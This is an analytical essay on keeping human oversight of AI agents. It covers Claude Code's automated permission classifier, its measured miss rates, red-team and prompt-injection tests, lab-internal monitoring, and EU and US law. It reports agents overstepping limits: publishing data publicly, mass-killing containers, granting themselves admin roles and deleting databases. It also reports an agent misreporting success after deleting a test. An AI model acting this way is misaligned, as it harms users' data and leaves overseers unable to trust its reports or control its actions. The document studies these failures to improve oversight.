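| No check | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Human approval | 3.46 | 6.54 |
| Automated check | 0.44 | 9.56 |

If only one company switches to the software, it earns 12.56, and if both switch, each earns 9.56. The dilemma disappears because the faster option is also the safer one, so no company has to give up business for safety. The automated check is also better than skipping review. According to Anthropic, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, preferred it both to approving every request and to turning the checks off.

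This result depends on what the software replaces. A careful expert with the right information might catch mistakes that the software misses, so a company that drops that kind of review would again be trading safety for speed. The 89% also comes from coding and may not hold for other work, since an email to a customer raises different questions from a command that deletes files. Anthropic says it used what it learned from coding to strengthen the check in its other products, but the published comparison covers only Claude Code.

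A better check may also encourage people to give agents more execution power. Anthropic says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. People miss about eight times as many dangerous commands as the software does, so the safety gain would disappear if agents attempted eight times as many. Output has risen by 25%, which suggests that users are still far from that point, but the gain could shrink as they leave agents running overnight.

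The change of default is therefore weak evidence that competition destroys effective oversight. Users found approval tedious, and Anthropic had a substitute that performed better in the company's own tests. It would be stronger evidence if companies turned off the automated check, or dropped expert review that catches mistakes, because their rivals had.

### Customers and insurers who want review

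Some people who gave up routine approval still approve consequential actions themselves. At Nuro, Zhou uses the automated check for all his own coding, but reads what the agent writes about colleagues' code before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, platform engineering manager Evan Magnussen configured the check not to approve messages to other people.

Kunsman turns it off when he works on Gusto's live infrastructure, and verifies each command himself. He explained that "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic recommends the same practice for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for its publicity, so they may be more careful than most. But their behaviour fits the two-company game, in which people keep reviewing where a mistake would hurt them more than the saved time would help.

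Business customers can also require this care from their suppliers. A bank that buys software could insist that a person approve every change to its payment system. If all its suppliers must accept the same condition, none gains by skipping review. The airline example suggests that such demands can be powerful if buyers can tell a safe supplier from a dangerous one.

Insurers could help when losses are rare. Suppose a company that skips review has a 1-in-25 chance each year of losing 100, an expected loss of 4 a year. It has an 82% chance of getting through five years without a loss, and its managers may conclude that review was unnecessary. If an insurer charges 4 a year more for unreviewed agents, the company has to pay for the risk every year. But the insurer should offer a discount only for reviewers who catch mistakes, which it could test by planting some. It is unclear how many insurers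 demand anything like this.

AI developers don't always put speed first either. OpenAI, for example, paused training of its most capable models for part of September 2026. All of these restraints depend on someone who can charge more, sue, wait or refuse to buy.

### War

Those restraints are weakest in war. Armed forces don't have customers who can switch to a safer supplier, and the people most at risk from a mistaken strike usually have little chance of compensation. Commanders may also believe that a slower decision will get their own soldiers killed. In the two-company game, if falling behind meant a loss of 20 instead of 3, a side would review only if its own expected loss from skipping review were more than 20. That expected loss may not include harm to the other side's civilians.

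The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI.

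Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public doesn't know whether Maven suggested the school as a target, whether Claude was involved, or what the person who approved the strike saw and how long they had to look at it. It also isn't established that pressure to keep up with an enemy caused anyone to shorten the review. The case shows how serious a targeting failure can be, but it isn't yet known how much of this one was due to AI or to competition.

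The pace alone doesn't prove that careful review was impossible. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, far too fast for one person. But if each target took half an hour to check, a staff of 21 on duty around the clock could check them all. A large military can assign that many reviewers, so the number of strikes matters less than how many people checked them and what information they had.

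Even Amodei's statement that a human decides does not settle this. If the records wrongly described the school as a military building, a person relying on them would probably have approved the strike, with or without AI. To catch the error, that person would have needed a recent image or another independent source, and enough time to check it.

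## Automated checks and limits set in advance

Anthropic's automated check now makes most of the routine decisions that Claude Code users used to click through. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 the check was on by default in interactive sessions on every plan, but runs started by other programs and a configuration for American health data still began with manual approval. OpenAI's Codex passes some approvals to a separate reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*). Companies can also remove the need for many approvals by limiting in advance what an agent can do.

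### What happens to one command

Suppose the storage agent runs in Claude Code. The employee has asked it to clean up the company's cloud storage, and it issues a command to delete the forty unopened buckets. Anthropic describes the path that such a command takes:

1. Fixed rules: the software immediately allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which developers can usually reverse. Users can add rules of their own, but the check ignores any that are broad enough to permit almost every command. None of these rules covers the deletion.
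2. Quick decision: a classifier, which is an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, answers yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. Closer look: if the quick answer is to block, the model reasons through the case. It considers whether a rule forbids the action, whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised it.
4. Result: an allowed command runs. A blocked one goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent tries a safer route or asks the user.

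The check should block this deletion. Its default rules contain more than twenty prohibitions, including one on mass deletion of cloud storage, and a general request to clean up doesn't authorise a batch of deletions. The agent might then ask the employee to approve the forty names. That would be the right moment to ask, but the employee still wouldn't know about the invoices.

The classifier wouldn't have information about them either, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands or the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the results because they may contain malicious instructions from a web page or file. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. The classifier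 missed the fewest when Anthropic also removed the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A drawback of this design is that if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether a file's destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

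Agents that delegate tasks to other agents need extra checks. An instruction from the first agent looks to the second just like a request from the user, so the classifier examines the task before the first agent hands it over. When the second agent returns its work, the classifier also examines that agent's actions, in case something the agent read during the task hijacked it.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, the run ends. A user asked at that point at least has a reason to be suspicious, unlike someone answering their fiftieth routine request.

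### Three actions it stopped

Anthropic uses the check for its own work with Claude Code and has described three actions that it blocked:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes in about 2,000 containers, the units in which the company's programs run. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors.
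- When someone asked for read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

Each time, Claude then found a safer way or consulted the user. A tired reviewer could easily have approved the billing role, because the request would have shown the role's name but not everything it permits. Anthropic selected these cases, so they show what the check can catch but not how often it does.

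At Gusto, a software company, the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Some of those actions were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how much harm the check prevented.

### How much it misses

In an early test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At a company with 1,000 harmless actions a day, that would be four wrongly blocked, compared with 85 for the quick decision alone.

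The full check reduces these interruptions but lets more harm through. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick decision missed 6.6% of them, and the full check missed 17%. With only 52 actions, the full check's true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

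The check improved after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting made-up attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

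The worst results come from an independent test of ambiguous permissions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs had very similar names. The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something the user hadn't authorised, and 115 of them (81%) went through. The check exempts many of these by design, but the classifier also allowed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine, and it blocked 32% of the safe ones.

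With the check on, Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 without it. In one group of tasks, which closely resembled the storage example, the agent had to delete old files from cloud storage without touching anyone else's. In that group, 78 of 84 unsafe actions went through.

Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test also dates from April 2026, before the improvements that followed Apollo's work. An AI model judged which actions were unsafe, though a person agreed with it on 44 of 50 judgments.

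The table applies each test's miss rate to the company that expects $1,000 of harm a day, as if all the company's harmful actions resembled those in that test.

| Harmful actions in the test | Share missed | Harm left per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | $57 |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | $70 |
| Obviously dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | $110 |
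| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping | 17% | $170 |
| Actions under ambiguous permissions | 81% | $810 |

The check is therefore much better at recognising a dangerous command than at judging whether the user allowed it. Other models vary widely in how well they judge permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether automated checks respect a user's authorisation. In one part of the test, three models each judged 24 pairs of related cases. One model judged both cases correctly in 4 pairs, another in 20 and the third in 23.

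Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested resistance to malicious instructions by hiding them in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models using the check. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without the check, so the models provided nearly all of the protection. The benefit of a check was clearer in Codex, where OpenAI's reviewer agent, which has since been updated, cut the success rate from 19% to 6%. An outside researcher did get past Claude Code's check in most of a small number of runs in August, though, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

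### Limits that need no judgement

Limits set in advance make some actions impossible, smaller or easier to undo, without having to interpret each action as a classifier does. In the expected-harm calculation, they lower either the chance of a harmful action (p) or the loss it causes (L). The table starts from the same company, with 1,000 actions a day, a 1 in 10,000 chance that each causes harm and a $10,000 loss when one does. The proportions are invented to show which term each limit changes.

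| Limit | Example | Effect | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Half of the harmful actions need access that the agent no longer has | p halves | $500 |
| Isolated environment | Half of the mistakes now happen in a copy that costs $100 to rebuild | Average L falls to $5,050 | $505 |
| Spending cap | The agent can't lose more than $4,000 at a time | L falls to $4,000 | $400 |
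| Delay | Someone notices and cancels 40% of harmful actions before they take effect | p falls by 40% | $600 |
| Reversible default | "Delete" means "archive", and the company restores 70% of losses for $500 each | Average L falls to $3,350 | $335 |
| No automatic approval | A person reviews the actions that carry 80% of the harm and catches 60% | p falls for those actions | $520 |

Limits and checks can also be combined. Narrow permissions and the reversible default would leave $168 of expected harm a day, and a check that stops 89% of that would reduce it to $18. This assumes that each measure works as well on the remaining mistakes as on the original ones, which is optimistic because mistakes that survive several safeguards are likely to be harder to catch.

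A cap has to limit the total loss, not just the size of each action. If the payment agent may send up to $10,000 at a time, a fault that pays 50 invoices twice could still cost far more, so the company also needs a daily limit. A generous cap may never restrict the agent's work. Ji and colleagues let each test run spend up to $5 and last ten minutes, and the 127 completed runs cost only $16 in total.

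In Claude Code's automatic mode, the rules never let the classifier approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. To send them, the user has to leave that mode or run the command personally. Companies can add prohibitions that apply even if an employee asks for the action. These rules work only if the classifier recognises the forbidden action, whereas an agent without the right password can't send the data at all.

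Limits enforced outside the model work equally well whether the agent has misunderstood its task, has been tricked by a malicious instruction or is pursuing a goal of its own. But somebody has to set them correctly. PocketOS lost its database because an access token had wider permissions than intended, and Anthropic's supposedly sealed tests had an open internet connection.

Limits also make agents less useful. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure every new ability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A company in a hurry may therefore give an agent wide access and rely on the classifier, which takes no effort to set up.

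### Autonomy that agents earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, proposes adjusting these limits over time. Its Principle 10 holds that people can't approve every action in a long workflow. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and supplemented by monitoring, batch review and help from AI. Under the principle, people can relax the approval requirements if an agent proves reliable, but developers should base this on data about its performance and not grant autonomy by default.

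This approach, called graduated autonomy, is appealing because people can focus on where they know least about the agent. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding tool that works this way. When a simulated user had approved 95% of earlier requests, the tool stopped asking that user to approve low-risk plans. It still paused for serious warning signs, such as changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user's history.

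If a tool relaxes its checks after many approvals, a tired user who approves actions without reviewing them could make an unreliable agent look reliable. It would be safer to relax the checks based on how many errors a person finds in a sample of finished work.

Even an accurate record may not predict what the agent will do on larger tasks. Suppose a payment agent has handled 5,000 invoices of up to $500 without a mistake. By the rule of thumb described earlier, the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.06%, so it can expect to lose no more than 30 cents per payment. If the company raised the limit to $50,000, the expected loss could reach $30 per payment even if the error rate stayed the same.

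The error rate could also be higher for larger payments. Large invoices attract more fraud and may have unusual terms, and the record doesn't show how the agent handles either. If the agent were pursuing a goal of its own, it might have had no reason to misbehave over $500.

To reduce this problem, the company could have the agent prepare large payments for a few months while a person makes them independently, then compare the two sets. It could also raise the limit in small steps and lower it again when the developer changes the model.

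### From approving to interrupting

Users already relax their supervision as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, experienced users of Claude Code used full automatic approval roughly twice as often as new users, and they also interrupted the agent roughly twice as often.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the results as much more freedom without much more intervention. That is fair in absolute terms, since about 91% of experienced users' turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts to when it stops) still ran without an interruption, though nobody knows how closely the users were watching.

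According to Anthropic, people supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also commonly interrupted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done that. Interruptions show that people are directing the agent's work, but they are weak evidence that people would stop a harmful command in time.

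Human supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. Among Anthropic's other business customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Claude makes up for part of this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Most of these questions were about things like which approach to take, and 11% of its stops were to get approval. But an agent that wrongly believes it has permission won't stop to ask for it.

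The study ended while manual approval was still the default. Its experienced users had probably learned when to interrupt partly by approving hundreds of individual actions. People who start with the automated check skip that stage, so they may not develop the same habits.

### Does a similar model miss the same things?

When one Claude model checks another, both may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. Eighty are careless slips, and the other 20 come from misreading an instruction in a way that a similar model would too. If the checking model catches 95% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, it misses 22 actions, 18 of which are misreadings.

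Adding a second copy of the classifier would still leave about 16 uncaught, nearly all of them misreadings. A different model that caught 80% of both kinds would leave only four or five. The average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a second check will add.

There are signs that this happens. Anthropic's classifier most often fails by accepting weak evidence that the user consented, the same mistake that leads an agent to overstep. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic said it used for the classifier.

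The check's miss rate also seems to depend on who chose the action. In the tester study and Apollo's attacks, someone else had inserted the harmful commands, so Claude's own misreadings couldn't have produced them, and the check missed 11% and 7% of them. In the two tests where it judged actions that a Claude model had chosen itself, it missed 17% and 70%. Shared blind spots could explain the difference, but the cases in those two tests were also vaguer, and any reviewer might have found them harder.

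A model can catch a mistake that an identical model is making if the two have different information. Separate copies of Mythos 5 did this when they saw pieces of its output in isolation. Claude Code's classifier has some of this independence because it doesn't see the agent's explanations. This doesn't help when both models misunderstand the user's words, since both read them.

Code review by a similar model also seems to help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a retrospective analysis found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site. Those bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time.

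To settle the question, researchers could show the same harmful actions to classifiers from several developers and count the actions that every classifier misses. This is feasible, since *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran Claude Code's check with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Until someone reports such a comparison, combining the classifier with fixed limits seems prudent, since those limits don't depend on how a model interprets an instruction. Adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem, because the testers caught very few of the commands that the software missed.

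### Do people still oversee the agents?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on how the company supervises its own agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at the same time, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it did most of the work while people gave general instructions and supervised. Automated monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that agents made that month.

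People could not have made those decisions. At one second each, a billion decisions would take more than 1,700 full-time employees a month. But only about 21,000 of the decisions were blocks, and eleven full-time employees could spend five minutes on each of those in a month.

As 杨 points out, the share of actions blocked doesn't measure danger. It also doesn't show how much the monitoring missed. Anthropic's figures are compatible with the monitoring missing either 17% or 81% of harmful actions. If every block was correct, about 4,400 harmful actions got through at the lower rate and about 91,000 at the higher one.

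To find out what the monitoring misses, people have to examine the actions it allowed. Reading a random sample isn't very efficient. If one allowed action in 100,000 is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 a day will find a harmful one about every hundred days. Planting harmful test actions works better, as it does for checking human reviewers. With 200 of them, a company could estimate a catch rate of 89% to within about four percentage points, provided the tests resemble the mistakes its agents make.

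Developers have an interest in finding that their own monitoring works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. It proposes that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test specific claims, for example that the monitors cover all internal use and would detect a rogue agent. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators similar access. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents.

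Such tests need repeating, because a monitor that works on one generation of agents may not work on the next. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make agents possible to monitor. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. Companies typically have one advanced model review another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Claude Code's classifier ignores the reasoning, so it would be less affected if that reasoning became a worse guide to what an agent is doing.

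People who leave routine decisions to an automated check can still oversee their agents if somebody writes the rules, tests the check, reads what it blocks and can shut the agents down. A user who accepts the default settings does much less. They can still stop the agent, but they may know about its work only from the summary it writes at the end. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the set of tests.

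## Laws and company rules that set a minimum of oversight

If a law requires every company to keep human oversight, none of them can win customers by dropping it. But while an inspector can easily check that an agent has an approval button, it is hard to check whether the person who presses it reads anything first.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most requirements in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

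Article 14 deals with human oversight. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". European law has therefore already adopted the principle that more autonomous systems need more oversight. It leaves the amount open, but lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

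- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

None of this requires a person to confirm an agent's actions. Article 14 requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police and border authorities.

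Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough, because many failures come from the way people delegate and supervise work. Such a log could show that an agent deleted forty buckets, but not whether anyone had looked at their names.

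Deployers have fewer duties. Under *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for agents. In the storage example, nobody would miss the invoices until an audit a year later, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the Opus 4.6 intrusion.

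A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). If a company earns an extra €3 million a year by skipping oversight and risks a €15 million fine, skipping is profitable on average when the chance of a fine is below 20% a year. The chance could well be lower than that, because careless approval looks much like careful approval from outside.

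### Which agents the Act covers

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, though agents are not a separate legal category. It calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". An agent has to meet Articles 12 and 14 only if it counts as high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as hiring, education, credit scoring or law enforcement.

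| Agent | Likely position under the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sold only for managing cloud storage | Not high-risk | Storage is not a listed use |
| Screens job applicants | High-risk | Hiring is a listed use |
| General office agent, advertised for any task | High-risk under draft guidelines | The provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses |
| Books gym classes for a private user | The user has no duties as a deployer | Personal use is exempt |
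| Selects targets for an army | Outside the Act | Exclusively military use is exempt |

So an agent's execution power doesn't determine whether the law classes it as high-risk. A coding agent that can wipe a company's database may not qualify, while an agent that only ranks résumés and can't change files does. This makes sense for a law partly meant to protect people from unfair decisions, but it leaves out most of the accidents in which agents have deleted data.

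The third row could cover many more agents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. Providers may respond by excluding hiring and credit scoring in all their materials. A customer who then turns the agent into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties.

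The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines treat complex and agentic systems as a whole, which should make it harder to escape the rules by splitting one hiring agent into several smaller ones. But the guidelines are not final and would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act binds providers anywhere in the world that sell in the EU, and also companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. An American provider therefore can't undercut a European one in the EU by leaving out oversight, though it can still do so in other markets.

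Research and testing before a system goes on the market are mostly exempt, so the high-risk rules probably would not have applied to the intrusions by Anthropic's internal research model and its early version of Opus 4.6. Separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most powerful ones to manage risks such as loss of control. But Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code of practice for these rules contains little concrete guidance on how to control agents and doesn't discuss emergency stops. In November 2026, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

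### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments delaying them took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged.

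As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 for another year. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) A company that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules until it significantly changes the design. That could happen within months, because developers often give their agents new models and regulators could treat a new model as a significant change.

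### Can people oversee agents in the way the law requires?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 "naively" assumes that people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt it or reverse its actions.

Speed is one obstacle to oversight, especially when agents start other agents. An agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds. A stop button would have satisfied the wording of the law, but it would have made no difference unless the software had also delayed the deletion.

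Gardhouse and colleagues add that a kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is hard for an agent in new situations. This is a good objection to automatic switches, but a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw, if they notice the problem in time to react.

Irreversible actions are another obstacle. Article 14 refers to a "safe state", but once an agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger, there is no safe state to return to. Article 14 allows providers to build in measures that prevent some of these cases, such as having the agent archive files instead of deleting them. An email like the one above, however, needs to be checked before the agent sends it.

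Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight costs money and can undermine the reason for using an agent, which is that it works without people. How serious this is depends on what regulators require. In the earlier example of ten agents, careful review of every request would take four people and cost $240 an hour. A trained supervisor, a working stop button and six months of logs would cost far less but catch less.

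The duties on deployers may be the weakest part of the law. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to design oversight measures and describe them to deployers, without clearly requiring deployers to carry them out. Article 26 can support a stricter reading, because it lets deployers organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that they implement them. Until a court or the Commission settles this, a deployer under pressure has a reason to choose the reading that costs less to follow.

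*AI Agents Under EU Law (2026)* concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, regulators will have to keep such agents off the market or accept less oversight than the Act seems to require.

### When a required reviewer does harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

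- Premise: these policies let governments use risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
- Premise: people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies describe.
- Conclusion: the policies give false reassurance, and so legitimise flawed systems that governments might otherwise have rejected.

Suppose a welfare office rejects an agent because it would wrongly stop payments to 100 families a year. Someone then proposes adding a human reviewer, and the office accepts the agent because it assumes the reviewer will catch 90% of the mistakes, leaving 10. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 86 families a year will wrongly lose their payments. They would have kept them if the promise of human review hadn't persuaded the office to use the agent.

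Green would require the agency to show, before using the system, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's proposal.

But the office might have bought the agent even without a reviewer. In that case the reviewer helps a little, reducing the number of families harmed from 100 to 86. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the promise of a reviewer changes the decision to use the system.

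Defenders of the EU Act can also argue that it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. High-risk systems have to meet separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at the risks that remain. It also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could use that word to ask for a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch, for example by planting some. But Article 14 doesn't mention such a test, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance rules contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them.

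The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person, such as a reviewer, who takes the blame after an accident involving an automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while this person protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

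In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's tendency to stop monitoring an automated car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

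The nearest person sometimes deserves some of the blame, as when a reviewer has enough time, information and authority but doesn't look. The EU Act also requires providers to design for oversight and deployers to support their overseers. Its treatment of automation bias is less helpful, because it calls for people who "remain aware" of the tendency, and the survey by Wu and colleagues suggested that awareness may not change much.

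### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to companies developing the most advanced models. The New York figures below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the Illinois figures come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | Main demands on large developers |
|---|---|---|
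| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Neither the California nor the New York law requires a person to confirm an agent's actions, and descriptions of the Illinois law mention no such requirement. The laws regulate developers and place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that lets an agent act freely in its own cloud storage has no duties under them.

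They are also aimed at much larger disasters than most agents have caused. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The deletion of PocketOS's database was far below that threshold. Under the law, one way a model could cause harm on that scale is by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

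The laws may still help keep oversight in place inside AI companies. In California, a large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The developer must follow the framework it publishes, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose framework promises human approval for some kinds of access therefore can't drop that promise without disclosing it publicly.

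A company can still openly drop a commitment to keep human reviewers, because it writes its own framework. Publishing the framework matters mainly because it helps rivals see whether the company keeps its reviewers. An outside audit, as in Illinois, is better evidence of that than the company's promise.

### How stock markets replaced human approval

Share trading became too fast for people to approve each order long before AI agents did. By 2010, computers were sending orders to American exchanges within thousandths of a second, and some brokers let customers trade through their systems with no checks. That November, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, adopted its Market Access Rule. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a set financial limit or looks like a mistake.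 People set the limits and review the controls instead of approving each order, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year.

The best-known failure came a year after the rule took effect. On August 1, 2012, the broker Knight Capital started using new trading software, which a technician had failed to copy to one of its eight servers. The SEC's 2013 order against the company describes what happened:

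1. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error. The company hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
2. When trading began, the eighth server ran an old, disused function that kept sending orders without recognising that it had already filled them.
3. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse.
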